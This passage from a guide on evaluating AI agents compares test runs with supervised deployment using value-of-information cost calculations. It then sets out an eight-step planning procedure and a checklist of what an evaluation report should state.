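A firm can also collect data by letting the agent do real jobs under supervision. The clearest advantage is that the work gets used, unlike the output of most test runs. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* accounts for a similar advantage in medical trials by counting the benefits people receive during data collection as well as those from a better decision afterwards.

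Suppose the $1,200 cost of a failure is $500 for the wasted run plus $700 in damage from acting on a bad result. A reviewer who charges $300 per job and catches every failure prevents the damage. The fee cancels the $300 gain from a success and raises the cost of a failure to $500 + $300 = $800. At an 80% success rate, a supervised job therefore loses $160 on average, and it provides the same information as a $500 test run for about a third of the price.

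| Planned uses | Best number of test runs | Net value | Best number of supervised jobs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 78 | $644,000 | 117 | $669,000 |
| 100 | 3 | $2,276 | 7 | $3,311 |

The supervised jobs count towards the planned uses. The relative advantage is largest for small projects, which can't support many test runs. Supervised jobs also avoid the bias from unrepresentative tasks, as long as the firm picks them at random. If employees hand over only the jobs they expect the agent to manage, the measured success rate will be too high for the other jobs.

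Limited deployment gives an accurate measure of reliability only if the reviewer catches the agent's failures. If the reviewer misses one failure in four, an agent with a true success rate of 80% appears to succeed 85% of the time, and the missed failures add an average of $35 in damage per job. Some failures, such as a subtle security hole, might not appear for months. Researchers at Princeton University report that most agents can't predict which tasks they will get wrong, so the firm can't rely on the agent to flag the jobs that need review. Limited deployment is also unsuitable for testing dangerous capabilities, because a single failure may be the disaster the test is meant to prevent.

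Delay can also favour deployment. A firm with the 90% prior already expects to earn $150 per use. If its 10,000 uses are spread over a year, holding back the agent for a five-day test gives up about $20,000, a fifth of the test's net value. The opposite mistake is to reject an agent and never learn more about it. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who, after limited experience, is inclined to drop a new drug that nobody else is studying. Dropping it would cut off the evidence that might have changed the director's mind.

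### A planning procedure

ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, divides a value-of-information analysis into steps that run from defining the decision to working out whether research is worth its cost. Adapted to long runs by an AI agent, the steps are:

1. Write down the options, including supervised use, and estimate how many times the agent will be used before it or the work changes.
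2. Estimate the gain from a success and the average cost of a failure, including rare severe ones, and calculate break-even reliability. If severe failures dominate the cost, look first for a way to contain them.
3. State a prior as a number of imagined successes and failures. Base it on earlier agents or a pilot, and repeat the later steps with a more hopeful and a more sceptical prior.
4. Calculate the value of perfect information. If it is less than the cost of the smallest useful evaluation, make the decision now.
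5. Calculate the expected gain for a range of sample sizes, such as 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 runs. Subtract the cost of the runs, tasks, setup, review and delay, and choose the size with the highest net value.
6. Estimate the likely bias from scoring, task selection and any fitted curve. If the planned runs would push the chance error below half of it, move the surplus money to review or more representative tasks.
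7. Compare the plan with supervised deployment, if a reviewer can catch failures before they do harm.
8. Fix the decision rule and the points at which you will look at the results, then start. After each batch, update the prior and repeat steps 4 to 6.

Someone who knows only that a project is large and the decision is close can start with 40 to 80 runs on different tasks. For a small project, two or three runs or a short supervised trial will often be enough.

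The published report should let a reader with a different prior or different stakes reach their own decision. Huang recommends setting the smallest difference that would matter beforehand and allowing "unresolved" as a result. Princeton University adds that a report should say whether its claims apply to supervised or fully autonomous use, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for one and not the other. A complete report would state:

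- the decision, the break-even reliability or other threshold, and the decision rule, with the date when the evaluator fixed them;
- the model, scaffold, tools and spending limit per run;
- where the tasks came from, how the evaluator selected them, and how many tasks, task families and repeats there were;
- the outcome of every run, including restarted and excluded runs, with the reasons;
- the success rate with its interval, and whether the interval covers only these tasks or the wider class of work;
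- how serious the failures were, with transcripts where possible;
- how the evaluator checked the scoring, how many results people reviewed, and the likely size of any remaining bias;
- the prior, if the decision used one, and whether other reasonable priors would change the decision;
- the total cost, divided into runs, tasks and review.
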